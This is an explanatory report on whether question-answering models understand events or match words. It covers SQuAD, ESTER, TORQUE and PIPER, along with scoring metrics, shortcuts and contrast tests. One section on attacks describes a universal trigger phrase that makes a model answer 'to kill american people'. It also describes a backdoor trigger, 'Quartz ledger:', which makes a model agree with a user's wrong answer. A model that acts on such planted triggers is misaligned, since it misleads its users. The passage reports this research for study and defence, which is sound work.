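# Event understanding and word matching in question-answering models: what adversarial tests show

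## What does it mean for a model to understand an event?

A question-answering model is a program that takes a question and returns an answer. In a reading comprehension task, the model also receives a passage and must base its answer on it. People often ask these models about events, for example who resigned, when a bridge reopened, or why a firm collapsed.

A model can answer questions about an event correctly by working out from the text what happened and to whom. It can also do so by matching words, because the words of a question often reappear in the passage next to the answer, where a program that only compares words will find it. A single right answer is not enough to tell which method the model used. Researchers therefore edit the passage or the question and check whether the model's answer changes exactly when the correct answer does.

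### What goes in and what comes out

One popular format is *extractive* answering, in which the model picks its answer out of the passage. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and highlighted each answer as a *span*, an unbroken stretch of the passage. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein explain in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) that an extractive model usually gives each token (a word or a piece of one) two scores, one for how likely it is to start the answer and one for how likely it is to end it. The best-scoring span becomes the answer.

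Given the sentence *The committee dismissed the director after the auditor exposed the fraud* and asked whom the committee dismissed, an extractive model should return the fourth and fifth words, "the director". It could not answer whether the committee acted fairly, because no words in the sentence say so. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of question-answering datasets, describes this as a trade-off of the format, which makes it fairly easy to settle what counts as a correct answer but hard to ask for anything that the text leaves unstated. Some later extractive datasets added questions with no answer in the passage, so a model can also fail by giving an answer when there is none.

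In *generative* answering, the model writes its answer word by word. Large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots, work this way. Given "Einstein was born in 1879" and a question about the year, an extractive model points to the fifth token, while a generative model writes "1879". Rogers and colleagues also describe two other formats, multiple choice (1879 or 1880?) and yes-or-no questions (was Einstein born in 1880?). The output looks much the same in every case, so the format is little guide to how hard the reading was. For questions about events, it matters that a generative model can use words that are not in the passage. It can answer that nobody lost their job, for example, even if the passage does not contain the word "nobody".

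In *natural language inference* (NLI), the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and no question. It has to choose a label: *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if it makes it false, or *neutral* if it leaves the matter open. To build an NLI dataset, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers photo captions and asked them to write one new sentence of each kind. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". For that photo, it is definitely true that there are animals outdoors, it might be true that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and it is definitely false that the pets are sitting on a couch.

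Even this simple task depends on deciding whether two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues consider one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking but are neutral if they describe two, and comparing their words can't settle which is the case. To keep the labels consistent, Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences to one photographed scene, which they say reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

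### Two ways to score an answer

*Exact match* gives a model credit only if its answer is identical to a reference answer, once the scorer has thrown out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced:

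F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the question is "When did the committee dismiss the director?" and the reference answer is "after the auditor exposed the fraud". The model returns "the auditor exposed the fraud". Ignoring articles, the reference has four words and the model's answer has three, all of which are in the reference. Precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4, and F1 is about 0.86, but exact match is zero. If a question has several reference answers, SQuAD's scorer uses the one that gives the highest score. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance at 86.8% F1 by comparing different people's answers to the same question.

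Token F1 can give a high score to an answer that gets the events wrong. If the model had answered "before the auditor exposed the fraud", three of its four words would still match, and it would score 0.75 despite putting the two events in the wrong order. Token F1 also ignores word order, so against the reference "the committee dismissed the director", the answer "the director dismissed the committee" scores 1.0. Because token F1 in effect only matches words, a high score is decent evidence that a model found the right region of the text, but much weaker evidence that it understood who did what.

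### The parts of an event

An event is something that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) draws the usual contrast between objects, which exist (a director), and events, which take place over time (a dismissal). Philosophers dispute nearly everything beyond that. *Event semantics*, meaning what a text conveys about its events, is a more useful notion for testing models, and linguists and computer scientists largely agree on its parts.

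Each event has an *event word*, the verb or noun that names it. The example sentence has two, "dismissed" and "exposed". A later sentence might refer to the first event with a noun, "the dismissal". *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field that turns text into structured records of events, where the standard name for such a word is "trigger". This report uses "event word" because "trigger" has a different meaning in research on attacks against models.

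Then come the participants and their roles. The *agent* is the one who acts, and the *patient* is the one to whom the thing happens. These roles belong to the event and not to positions in the sentence. In *The director was dismissed by the committee*, the director has become the grammatical subject and is still the patient. Wellwood (2026), in *Events and Argument Structure*, reviews sixty years of work on writing this down in logic. The basic move, which goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, is to treat the sentence as a claim that a certain event exists, and later linguists attached each participant to the event through a separate role. In that style the example becomes:

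∃e₁ ∃e₂ [ Dismiss(e₁) & Agent(e₁, committee) & Patient(e₁, director) & Expose(e₂) & Agent(e₂, auditor) & Patient(e₂, fraud) & After(e₁, e₂) ]

In words, there are two events. The committee dismissed the director, and the auditor exposed the fraud, with the dismissal coming after the exposure. The notation makes each part a separate claim, so anyone who accepts the whole must accept any part of it, for instance that the committee did something, or that something happened to the director. Answering "Who was dismissed?" means filling the gap in Patient(e₁, ?).

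Time and place are also parts of an event, although a text often leaves them out. *ESTER* (Han, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) defines an event as an event word with its subject, object, time and location, and lets annotators infer some of these. For example, an event in a news story with no date probably happened at about the time of writing.

An event may also be finished or unfinished. Wellwood gives the standard contrast. If Ann was running in the park, then she ran in the park, but if Ann was drawing a circle, it does not follow that she drew one, because she may have been interrupted before finishing.

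Finally, events stand in relations to one another. Li and colleagues list order in time, cause, and the relation of part to whole, and treat separately whether two phrases refer to the same event. ESTER covers five relations, including what might have happened otherwise. Tests of current language models still use this division. *From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026) has separate tasks for event words, time, sub-events, and whether events are the same. In the example, "after" gives only the order of events. Most people will also reasonably infer that the committee dismissed the director *because of* the fraud.

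### A reader and a word matcher

A reader who is asked "Who was dismissed?" about the example sentence works out that a dismissal took place, that the committee carried it out and that the director was dismissed, and so answers "the director".

A word matcher can reach the same answer with a much simpler rule. Because the question contains "who", the matcher looks in the passage for words that name an individual person, which excludes "committee". It then picks the one closest to "dismissed", a word that appears in both the question and the passage. "Director" is closer than "auditor", so the matcher correctly answers "the director".

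Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe a real question that the same sort of rule can answer. The passage introduces Leo Strauss, adds that "he was born in Germany", and later mentions that he wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli*. The question is where the author of that book was born. A careful reader connects the author to Strauss and Strauss to "he". A program can answer without making either connection, because "where" calls for a place and Germany is the place nearest to "born".

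Small edits separate the two. Begin by swapping the roles: *The director dismissed the committee after the auditor exposed the fraud.* Every word is the same as before. In the logical notation, only the fillers of Agent and Patient have changed places. The reader now answers "the committee", and the word matcher still answers "the director". (Psycholinguistic test sets contain pairs of the same kind, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) uses on language models.)

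A slightly better matcher would pass this test. Suppose it returns the noun phrase that follows "dismissed". It answers correctly on both the original and the swapped version, though it understands dismissals no better than the first matcher did. It fails when the sentence is reworded but the event stays the same: *The director was dismissed by the committee after the auditor exposed the fraud.* The noun phrase after "dismissed" is now "the committee", which is the wrong answer. An edit that exposes one simple rule can therefore miss another, and a model that passes one kind of edit may just have a better rule.

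Changing "after" to "before" gives *The committee dismissed the director before the auditor exposed the fraud.* The answer to "Who was dismissed?" stays the same, so the test question has to concern what the edit altered, such as whether the dismissal or the exposure happened first. The right answer changes from the exposure to the dismissal. Any rule that ignores "before" and "after" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it gets exactly one wrong. Testing only the original sentence could miss this error, because a program that always picks the second clause would get it right. The edit also weakens the inference that the exposure led to the dismissal, since a committee that acted before the fraud came to light may have had quite different reasons.

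The third edit changes whether the event was completed: *The committee was about to dismiss the director after the auditor exposed the fraud.* The question "Who was dismissed?" now has no answer in the passage, since the director may have resigned first. A word matcher still answers "the director" because "dismiss" and "director" appear close together. An extractive model whose training data always had an answer in the passage cannot respond correctly, however well it understands the sentence, because its output format has no option for "nobody". NLI can express the difference, since the correct label for the hypothesis "The committee dismissed the director" changes from entailment to neutral.

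### A working criterion

These cases suggest that a model's answers should stay the same when only the wording changes and should change when the event does. We can test the first requirement with a *meaning-preserving change*, such as the passive version of the example, and the second with an *event-changing edit*, such as the role swap.

A model that understands an event should keep its answer when only the wording changes and change it when the relevant facts change. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A program that answers "the director" to everything is unaffected by rewording, and one that picks a new answer at random after every edit will often change its answer when it should. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) call a model *oversensitive* if it reacts to differences that don't matter and *overly stable* if it fails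 to react to differences that do. Oversensitivity is a familiar problem in image recognition, where noise too faint to see can change how a program classifies a photograph. Jia and Liang set out to expose overstability in reading-comprehension models. In their example, one sentence says that Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880 and another says that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881, so only the person and the year differ.

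Researchers can edit the question instead of the passage. One ESTER passage describes European support for Albania during an armed revolt. One question about it is what would happen if Europe did *not* support the country, and the answer is that the president would be ousted. Removing the negation makes that answer wrong, though nearly every word of the question stays the same. Han and colleagues argue that such near-identical questions help distinguish robust reasoning from pattern matching.

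Ray Choudhury and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They say a system has human-level competence at a task only if it performs the task correctly, relies mainly on information that a competent person would also find relevant, and keeps doing so in new settings that would not trouble such a person. The two-part criterion directly addresses correctness and consistency, but it addresses reliance on relevant information only indirectly, because answers do not show which words produced them. The same researchers consider "understanding" a misleading term for what these systems do, and would rather ask whether a model used valid strategies to find and combine information. The two-part criterion is compatible with that view, because it describes behaviour and leaves open whether the model has any inner experience.

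### Cues, shortcuts and attacks

A model should still pay attention to individual words. Li and colleagues name "because" and "therefore" as explicit signals of cause, and people rely on them constantly. If the committee dismissed the director *because* the auditor exposed the fraud, a model that answers a "why" question with the words after "because" is using good evidence. Other cues take more interpretation. In one SQuAD passage, precipitation "falls under gravity", and to find the cause, a model must read "under" as causal, though the word usually describes location.

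The word "because" is a *spurious cue* when a model relies on it even though the passage supports a different answer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a SQuAD model. The passage says that Nikola Tesla walked eight to ten miles a day for exercise, and the question is why he walked. The model answers correctly at first, but when the researchers add "why how because to kill american people" to the end of the passage, it answers "to kill american people". The added string contains "because" followed by a phrase, but it gives no reason for Tesla's walks or anything else.

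A spurious cue is a feature of the text that goes with the right answer in a dataset but stops doing so when the event or the wording changes. In a well-known case from natural language inference (NLI), *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that negation in the hypothesis is correlated with the label "contradiction", and that such cues can help a program find the label without receiving the premise. Negation is a good reason to suspect a contradiction only if one has read both the premise and the hypothesis.

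A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without the reasoning that the questions were meant to require. Returning the person named nearest to the word "dismissed" is a shortcut. An unfamiliar rule is not necessarily a shortcut, since, as Ray Choudhury and colleagues allow, a model may pick up a valid pattern that people had missed. Many shortcuts rely on *lexical overlap*, the words that a question shares with the passage or with one of its sentences. Test designers still plan for this. In *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026), language models must pick the cause of a real-world event, and some wrong options share names or keywords with the event.

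An *adversarial test* alters inputs to make a model with a particular weakness fail. According to Jia and Liang, such a test is fair only if a person would still judge the expected answer correct and the altered input stays close to the original.

A *trigger phrase* is a fixed string that pushes a model towards a chosen answer on many inputs. Wallace and colleagues find these phrases by running an automated search on a trained model, so the attack doesn't require tampering with the model's training.

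A *backdoor* is a link between a trigger phrase and an answer that someone has planted in a model through its training data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes this as a poisoning attack. In an example from Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small language model correctly names Lima as the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito, but agrees with the user when the words "Quartz ledger:" precede the question.

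## What do reading tests about events ask, and how do models score?

Questions in SQuAD and most similar datasets are about the participants in a single event. For a news story about a landslide, one might be "What trapped a woman?", and a single sentence usually holds the answer. For *TORQUE*, Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) wanted questions such as "What started before the woman became trapped?" To answer that, a reader has to find the events in the whole passage and work out their order.

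TORQUE covers the order in which events happen, while ESTER, the source of the earlier example about Albania, covers five other relations between events. Crowdworkers wrote the questions for both datasets, using short passages from the same collection of news articles.

### Five relations between events

For ESTER, Han and colleagues gave crowdworkers three- or four-sentence passages, each with at least seven event words. The workers wrote 6,018 questions about 1,887 passages and highlighted answers of up to twelve words. Every question and answer had to contain an event word, and a question could have several answers.

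In the Albania passage, Europe plans to help the country recover, with an aid operation and early elections. The Albanian premier is meeting EU officials and promises, in return, more dialogue with armed rebels who want to oust the president. A multinational force is to provide security while aid arrives. The workers' questions about this passage illustrate all five relations.

| Relation | Definition | Question | Answer |
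|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | According to the passage, if the first event happens, the second definitely will | What led to the premier's meeting with EU officials? | "Europe planned for getting stricken Albania back on to its feet" |
| Conditional | The first event helps bring about the second but does not guarantee it | What could one expect after the dispatch of the force? | "pull Albania back from the brink"; "getting stricken Albania back on to its feet" |
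| Counterfactual | The second event may happen if the first does not | What would happen if Europe didn't support Albania? | "oust President Sali" |
| Sub-event | One event is part of a larger one | What did the efforts to pull Albania back from the brink include? | Sending the force; bringing in aid; support for the aid operation and elections |
| Coreference | Two phrases describe the same event | What does "pull Albania back from the brink" refer to? | "getting stricken Albania back on to its feet" |

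A sub-event's participants, time and place must be the same as those of the larger event or fall within them, and two events are coreferent only if all three are identical. Causal and conditional questions are harder to tell apart, and workers and researchers sometimes disagreed about which type a question was. Overall they agreed well on the five types (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.794, where 1 is perfect agreement).

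The phrase "getting stricken Albania back on to its feet" appears in the answers to three of the five questions. A program that always returned this phrase would get the coreference question exactly right and score about 0.84 token F1 on the causal question, without distinguishing the two relations.

### How models and people scored on ESTER

Han and colleagues *fine-tuned* several language models, training them further on ESTER's questions. One was UnifiedQA-large, a generative model with 770 million parameters that had already been trained on many other question-answering datasets. Another was RoBERTa-large, a model half that size, which extracted its answers from the passage.

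ESTER has three scores. Token F1 pools the words of all the answers to a question. Exact match is stricter than in SQuAD, because the model must return every reference answer word for word and nothing else. The top-answer score only requires the first answer to contain a correct event word.

| | Token F1 | Exact match | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA-large | 63.3 | 22.1 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 66.1 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
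| People | 79.6 | 36.0 | 100 |

The human scores come from two of the researchers, who answered 100 test questions, 20 for each relation. Han and colleagues then compared the answers that the two agreed on with the reference answers. With so few questions, sampling error alone could move the human exact-match score by about nine points either way. The gap between people and models would probably be wider on the same mix of questions, because causal and conditional questions, on which the models did best, make up 62% of the test set but only 40% of the human sample.

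Even people who had helped to define the relations matched the reference answers exactly only about a third of the time, although they always named a correct event first. Many exact-match failures must therefore come from disagreements about where an answer begins or how many events to list. The top-answer score better shows whether a model found the right event, and UnifiedQA-large scored 16.5 points below people on that measure.

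RoBERTa-large had the best token F1 of any model but a poor exact-match score. The model labels each token as beginning an answer, continuing one or lying outside, but the tokens it selects don't have to form a complete phrase. One passage reports that Serbs dropped a threatened boycott after the Serbian president intervened, and the question is what could have happened without the intervention. UnifiedQA-large answered "a boycott". RoBERTa-large returned three fragments: "the", "bs" and "lifted their threat of a boycott". Token F1 gives credit for the last fragment because it contains "boycott", even though it describes the opposite event. When Han and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to put more weight on answer tokens, F1 kept rising long after exact match had begun to fall.

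Some of this comes from the output format, even though it looks like matching words without grasping the event. Lu, Pergola and colleagues (*Event Knowledge Incorporation with Posterior Regularization for Event-Centric Question Answering*, 2023) later gave RoBERTa-large a simpler labelling scheme and adjusted the weights. Its top-answer score on ESTER's development set (questions set aside for tuning) rose from 66.7 to 77.4, although the model received no new information about events.

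Fine-tuning UnifiedQA-large on 500 to 1,000 ESTER questions gave nearly the same scores as using all 4,547 training questions, and the second half of the training data added at most 1.2 points on any measure. Without any ESTER training, the model put a correct event word in its first answer 66.5% of the time. A few hundred examples are enough to teach a model what an ESTER answer looks like. They might also teach it simple associations between question words and answers, which the learning curve does not distinguish from a better understanding of events.

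The wording of a question usually reveals which relation between events it is about. Han and colleagues found that "why" and "what caused" are common in causal questions, "included" in sub-event questions and "not" in counterfactual ones. These cues are legitimate, since the relation has to be clear from the question. But a model could learn from them to return a list whenever "included" appears, because sub-event questions have about three answers on average and the other types have one or two. Models did fairly well on counterfactual questions by F1 and exact match despite having only 294 training examples, and Han and colleagues suggest that the models may have used the negation as a cue.

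One way to check this is to ask pairs of questions that differ only in the cue, such as the Albania question with and without its "not". Han and colleagues proposed such a test but did not run it, so a model could get a high average score on ESTER while ignoring the "not".

### Contrast questions about time

TORQUE does include such pairs. Its passages are two sentences long, and the answer to each question is the set of event words that fit it, which may be empty. Each item in the set is a single word, such as "landslide", so there is little room for the disputes over phrase boundaries that affect ESTER.

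Ning and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "He ate his breakfast and went out." Asked what happened after he ate his breakfast, a model can choose "went" without understanding "after", because the sentence contains only two events and the question already mentions the eating. The researchers therefore had workers write *contrast questions*, which keep the event but change the time relation, such as what happened *before* he ate his breakfast or *while* he was eating it. The sentence contains no correct answer to either question. The workers had to make sure that each new question had a different answer from the original, and about half of the 21,200 questions they wrote are modifications of this kind.

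Older models handled these changes badly. Ning and colleagues tested a version of BERT, an early language model, trained on SQuAD and additional unanswerable questions. When they asked what happened before, after and while the woman was trapped, it answered "a landslide" each time. The landslide came before she was trapped, so the answer is wrong at least for "after".

TORQUE scores each contrast group as a whole. *Consistency* is the percentage of groups in which the model reaches an F1 of at least 80% on every question. The paper's main text instead requires every answer to match exactly, but the caption to the results and later papers use the 80% threshold. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on TORQUE, had an F1 of 75.2 but a consistency of 34.5. The human scores were 95.3 and 82.5, based on one of the researchers answering 100 questions.

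RoBERTa-large lost about 41 points when it had to get whole groups right, while the person lost 13. Some loss is inevitable, since even scattered mistakes make many groups count as wrong. But the average of 75 overstated how well the model distinguished "before" from "after".

Later fine-tuned models made little progress. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Chaining Event Spans for Temporal Relation Grounding*, built a model that considers all the questions about an event together and uses its provisional answers to estimate when each event started and ended. Its best run reached an F1 of 76.9 and a consistency of 38.1, the same consistency as a 2022 system. Seeing the related questions together also gave the model an advantage over models that answer each question separately.

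Kim and colleagues designed their training method to fix a flaw in earlier ones, which treated two questions as similar if they had the same answers. A long event can answer both what happened *while* a team was travelling and what probably ended *after* that. The shared answer is a coincidence, and training on it makes a model confuse two different time relations.

Lu, Pergola and colleagues tried instead to build knowledge of events into training. Both datasets mark the event words in each passage, so a model can learn to predict a score *s* for each sentence, with a target of 1 if the sentence contains an answer event and −1 if it doesn't. The extractive model then multiplies each word's answer probability by *e^s*, using the score of the sentence the word is in. For the generative model, they added a training penalty for producing event words that don't belong in the answer.

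The gains were mostly small. On the TORQUE development set, consistency rose from 36.1 to 37.5 and F1 from 75.8 to 76.2 compared with RoBERTa-large under the same labelling scheme, while exact match stayed at 50.8. On the ESTER development set, the top-answer score rose from 77.4 to 81.7. The pattern makes sense because identifying the sentence that contains an answer event helps a model find the event, but not determine whether it came before or after another.

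The ESTER and TORQUE scores above are out of date because they come from fine-tuned models with hundreds of millions of parameters, far smaller than the language models most people use today. Some newer work still scores near-identical questions together. *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a group of such questions as inconsistent if the model gets any of them wrong.

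### Large language models on PIPER

*PIPER* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines questions from existing datasets, including ESTER, into a benchmark of 18,366 items. It excludes questions whose answers are not in the passage, so that a model would not need outside facts. Some items require a written answer, and in others the model picks an option or judges whether a statement follows.

Given no worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 73.3 on questions about time, 73.8 on cause, 64.2 on counterfactuals and 51.9 on a combined category of sub-event and conditional questions. It scored 27.1 on the 108 ESTER items in that last category.

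GPT-4o's low score does not mean that it misunderstood 73% of the events, because PIPER scores written answers by their word overlap with the reference answer, averaging exact match and token F1. On the same measure, the two people who answered a broader sample of ESTER questions would have scored about 58. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 17.5% of them from ESTER's training questions, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 scored 37.9 on the 108 items. It more likely beat GPT-4o because it had learned how ESTER's annotators phrase answers than because it understood events better.

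Answer format may also explain why *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, lowered GPT-4o's average on causal questions from 73.8 to 68.9. GPT-4o improved slightly on all three causal datasets that offered fixed choices, and its average fell only because its score on written answers dropped from 46.2 to 21.6. If step-by-step reasoning had damaged its grasp of cause, the fixed-choice scores should have fallen too. Lu, Tian and colleagues instead attribute drops under chain-of-thought prompting to errors that build up during the reasoning and to missing knowledge about events. Reasoning models did not stand out either; DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.3 on the 108 ESTER items.

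The clearest evidence of a model ignoring the passage comes from PIPER's training experiments. Lu, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models (Qwen1.5, LLaMA-2 and DeepSeek) on the 10,000 examples. Scores on most datasets rose sharply. But on TRACIE, where the model must judge whether a statement about the order of events follows from a story, all three scored exactly 50.0 because they had learned to answer "positive" whatever the story was. Their overall averages still rose, so this failure can't be seen from the averages alone.

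To reduce the influence of answers the model would give without reading, the researchers ran each training example with and without the passage. They then subtracted half of the no-passage score for each possible next word from its score with the passage. They also trained the model to give similar output when they cut irrelevant events from the passage. Qwen1.5 scored 76.0 on TRACIE with both changes, and about the same with either one alone.

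### Adding an event graph to the prompt

A model may fail an event question because it has trouble working out from the text how the events are related, or because it can't use the relations once it has them. Kadam and Ferraro (2025), in *TAG-EQA*, tried to help with the first problem by giving models a list of relations between the events in a passage, such as "riot police deployed" *blocks* "protest rally". Human annotators wrote these lists, known as event graphs, so the results are an upper bound on what program-generated graphs could achieve.

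The questions have yes-or-no answers. Each model received the passage, the graph or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in some of the main conditions. "Worked examples" means the prompt included three solved questions. The small set has 1,024 questions.

| Model and prompt | Passage | Graph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, worked examples, full set | 70.2 | 70.5 | 79.4 |
| QwQ, worked examples, small set | 78.3 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
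| T5-XXL, worked examples, full set | 58.5 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3.5, worked examples, small set | 52.7 | 63.0 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought, small set | 72.3 | 71.1 | 70.6 |

QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, gained nine points from the graph on the full set and none on the small one. The graph helped GPT-3.5 but slightly lowered the score of the stronger GPT-4o. T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, lost almost seven points when it received both.

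Kadam and Ferraro report an average gain of about 5%, and up to 12% when the prompt contains no worked examples. The 12% figure depends on QwQ scoring 78.8 with the graph alone and 66.8 with the passage. An appendix to the paper gives 66.8 for both, which would mean no gain. On the small set, the two scores are nearly identical (68.1 and 68.0).

The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the questions in the dataset, so a program that always answered "no" would beat T5-XXL in every condition and QwQ in most of them. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the models used the graph to reason about events. Comparing accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions would help show whether a graph improves a model's reasoning or just makes it answer "no" more often.

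### Newer models on harder questions

*From Single- to Cross-Document*, published in July 2026, tests more recent models on Chinese news. A model receives two events and must choose the relation between them. The researchers left out pairs connected by obvious words such as "afterward" or "because", and favoured pairs that models such as GPT-4o had initially got wrong. Both choices make the questions harder than ones drawn at random from the news.

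These are the results when both events come from the same article, in percent:

| Relation (number of options) | GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | Claude-4.5-Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time (4) | 66.0 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| Cause (4) | 63.7 | 63.0 | 67.8 |
| Part of a larger event (3) | 80.3 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
| Same event or not (2) | 97.4 | 95.0 | 97.0 |

All three models were almost perfect at telling whether two phrases described the same event. On questions about time and cause, they scored well above chance but got about a third wrong. In a harder task, the models read several articles and had to pick the longest valid chains of causes from four to six options. Claude-4.5-Opus scored 58.1%, GPT-5.2-Pro 43.8% and Gemini-3-Pro 21.6%.

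The obvious cue words were missing, so models could not have reached the correct answers simply by matching on "because". The errors are harder to interpret. Language models produced the labels, and a check of 100 of them found 82% correct. People then reviewed every item in the finished benchmark, but there is no human score to show how many questions a careful reader would get right. Claude-4.5-Opus may also have had an advantage, since the researchers name it as an example of the stronger model that settled the label when three others disagreed. Newer versions of all three models tested have since come out, so these scores are a lower bound on what the best models can now do.

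## How can a model answer correctly by matching words?

One SQuAD passage reports that hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014 and released executives' emails. The question is when they got into the email system. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, cut this question down to its first word, "When", and gave it to BiDAF, a leading reading-comprehension model of the time. BiDAF answered "November 2014". The passage contains no other date, so the model could answer correctly without identifying the event in the question.

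### Five shortcuts

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines five shortcuts that earlier researchers had found in extractive models. Each shortcut gives the right answer to many real questions. The invented examples below show how each can fail.

| Shortcut | Text and question | Shortcut's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
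| Closeness: take the phrase nearest to the question's words | "Ortega, not Lind, sold the mill." Who sold the mill? | Lind | Ortega |
| Shared words: look where the passage repeats most of the question | "The firm tried to sell the mill in 1990. It found a buyer in 1994." When did the firm sell the mill? | 1990 | 1994 |
| Keyword match: prefer an answer that repeats a rare word from the question | "The dock strike ended in April and the mill walkout in May." Which strike ended in May? | The dock strike | The mill walkout |
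| Entity type: take the first person, place or date of the kind the question asks for | "The bridge closed in March and reopened in June." When did the bridge reopen? | March | June |
| Answer length: prefer a short answer | "The committee met because the auditor had exposed the fraud." Why did the committee meet? | The fraud | Because the auditor had exposed the fraud |

A model can combine these rules, as the word matcher did when it looked for a person close to "dismissed". The first two rules also explain why a distractor sentence that puts the question's words next to a wrong answer can mislead a model. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) adds two shortcuts based on position: choosing an answer near the start of the passage, and choosing one on a particular side of the question's subject.

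### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

To measure how much a model relies on a shortcut, researchers split a test set into questions the shortcut can solve and questions it can't, then compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. One shortcut is to choose an answer close to words from the question. To test for it, Mikula and colleagues count the words between the right answer and the nearest word that also appears in the question, and divide SQuAD's questions at a chosen distance.

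The researchers repeatedly draw 800 questions from each group to get a range of plausible exact-match scores for each. The measured gap is the bottom of the better group's range minus the top of the worse group's range, or zero if the ranges overlap. Suppose the model scores between 84 and 88 on questions with a nearby answer and between 73 and 78 on the others. The gap is 84 − 78 = 6 points, although the averages differ by about 10. Measuring the gap this way makes the estimate cautious, but the researchers also choose the dividing point between the groups that produces the largest gap, which raises the estimate somewhat.

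Štefánik and colleagues applied this method to ten models trained on SQuAD. The table shows how much of its accuracy each model lost, in percent, when the shortcut didn't work. On average, BERT-base relied on the shortcuts most and ELECTRA-large least.

| Shortcut | BERT-base | ELECTRA-large | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 11.6 | 5.0 | 4.1–11.6 |
| Entity type | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.1–3.7 |
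| Keyword match | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2–3.6 |
| Shared words | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1–1.5 |
| Answer length | 16.8 | 11.0 | 10.2–16.8 |

Answer length has the largest effect, but it is poor evidence of a shortcut because people also find it harder to mark the exact boundaries of a long answer. SQuAD's test questions have answers from several people, so Mikula and colleagues could measure the same gap for humans. Only answer length produced a considerable human gap, and it affected most models about as much as it affected people.

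Closeness is therefore the clearest sign of word matching in the table. Even so, BERT-base probably answered most of the questions where closeness failed correctly. A model can rely on a shortcut for some questions and answer the rest in other ways.

Splitting a dataset into easy and hard questions can exaggerate a model's weakness. Sugawara and colleagues created a hard subset of SQuAD by removing questions that BiDAF could answer from their first two words, as well as questions whose answer was in the sentence most similar to the question. BiDAF's exact match fell from 67.9 on all questions to 38.7 on this subset. Some of this drop comes from the selection, because the first filter removes questions that BiDAF got right. The effect is obvious on MCTest, a multiple-choice dataset with four options, where another model scored 4.3% on the hard subset, although guessing would give 25%.

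A model that answers correctly without the full input may be using knowledge rather than a shortcut. For example, it may know the subject well enough to recognise a true option without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that language models are much more accurate on multiple-choice questions they can answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate than average on those where that success depends on a shortcut.

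### Why models learn shortcuts

Training rewards right answers, however the model reaches them. If most training questions can be answered with a shortcut, a model can reduce its errors quickly by learning the shortcut first. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with two synthetic datasets built from SQuAD. Every question came in two versions, one with a shortcut and one that required the model to recognise a paraphrase.

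The first dataset, with 7,072 pairs, concerns entity type. One question asks when Luther graduated. In the hard version, the passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. The model has to connect graduating with receiving a degree to choose between the dates. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about 1501, so the model can answer by picking the only date, 1506.

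The second dataset has 8,514 pairs and concerns words shared by the question and the passage. For the question "Why do these defections occur?", the shortcut passage contains a sentence with almost the same wording as the question, along with a paraphrase of that sentence. The hard passage contains only the paraphrase, "Most of these errors are caused by economic or financial factors". Lai and colleagues made the paraphrases by machine-translating sentences from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English. The results were sometimes clumsy, as in the use of "errors" for "defections". Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions and could answer 76.

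The researchers trained BiDAF and BERT-base on sets of questions in which the share of shortcut questions ranged from 0% to 90%. As that share rose from 0% to 90%, BiDAF's F1 on the hard questions in the first dataset fell from 69 to 55, while its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. Once shortcut questions made up more than 70% of the training set, BiDAF could no longer answer the hard version of the Luther question. BERT-base scored higher overall but followed the same trend.

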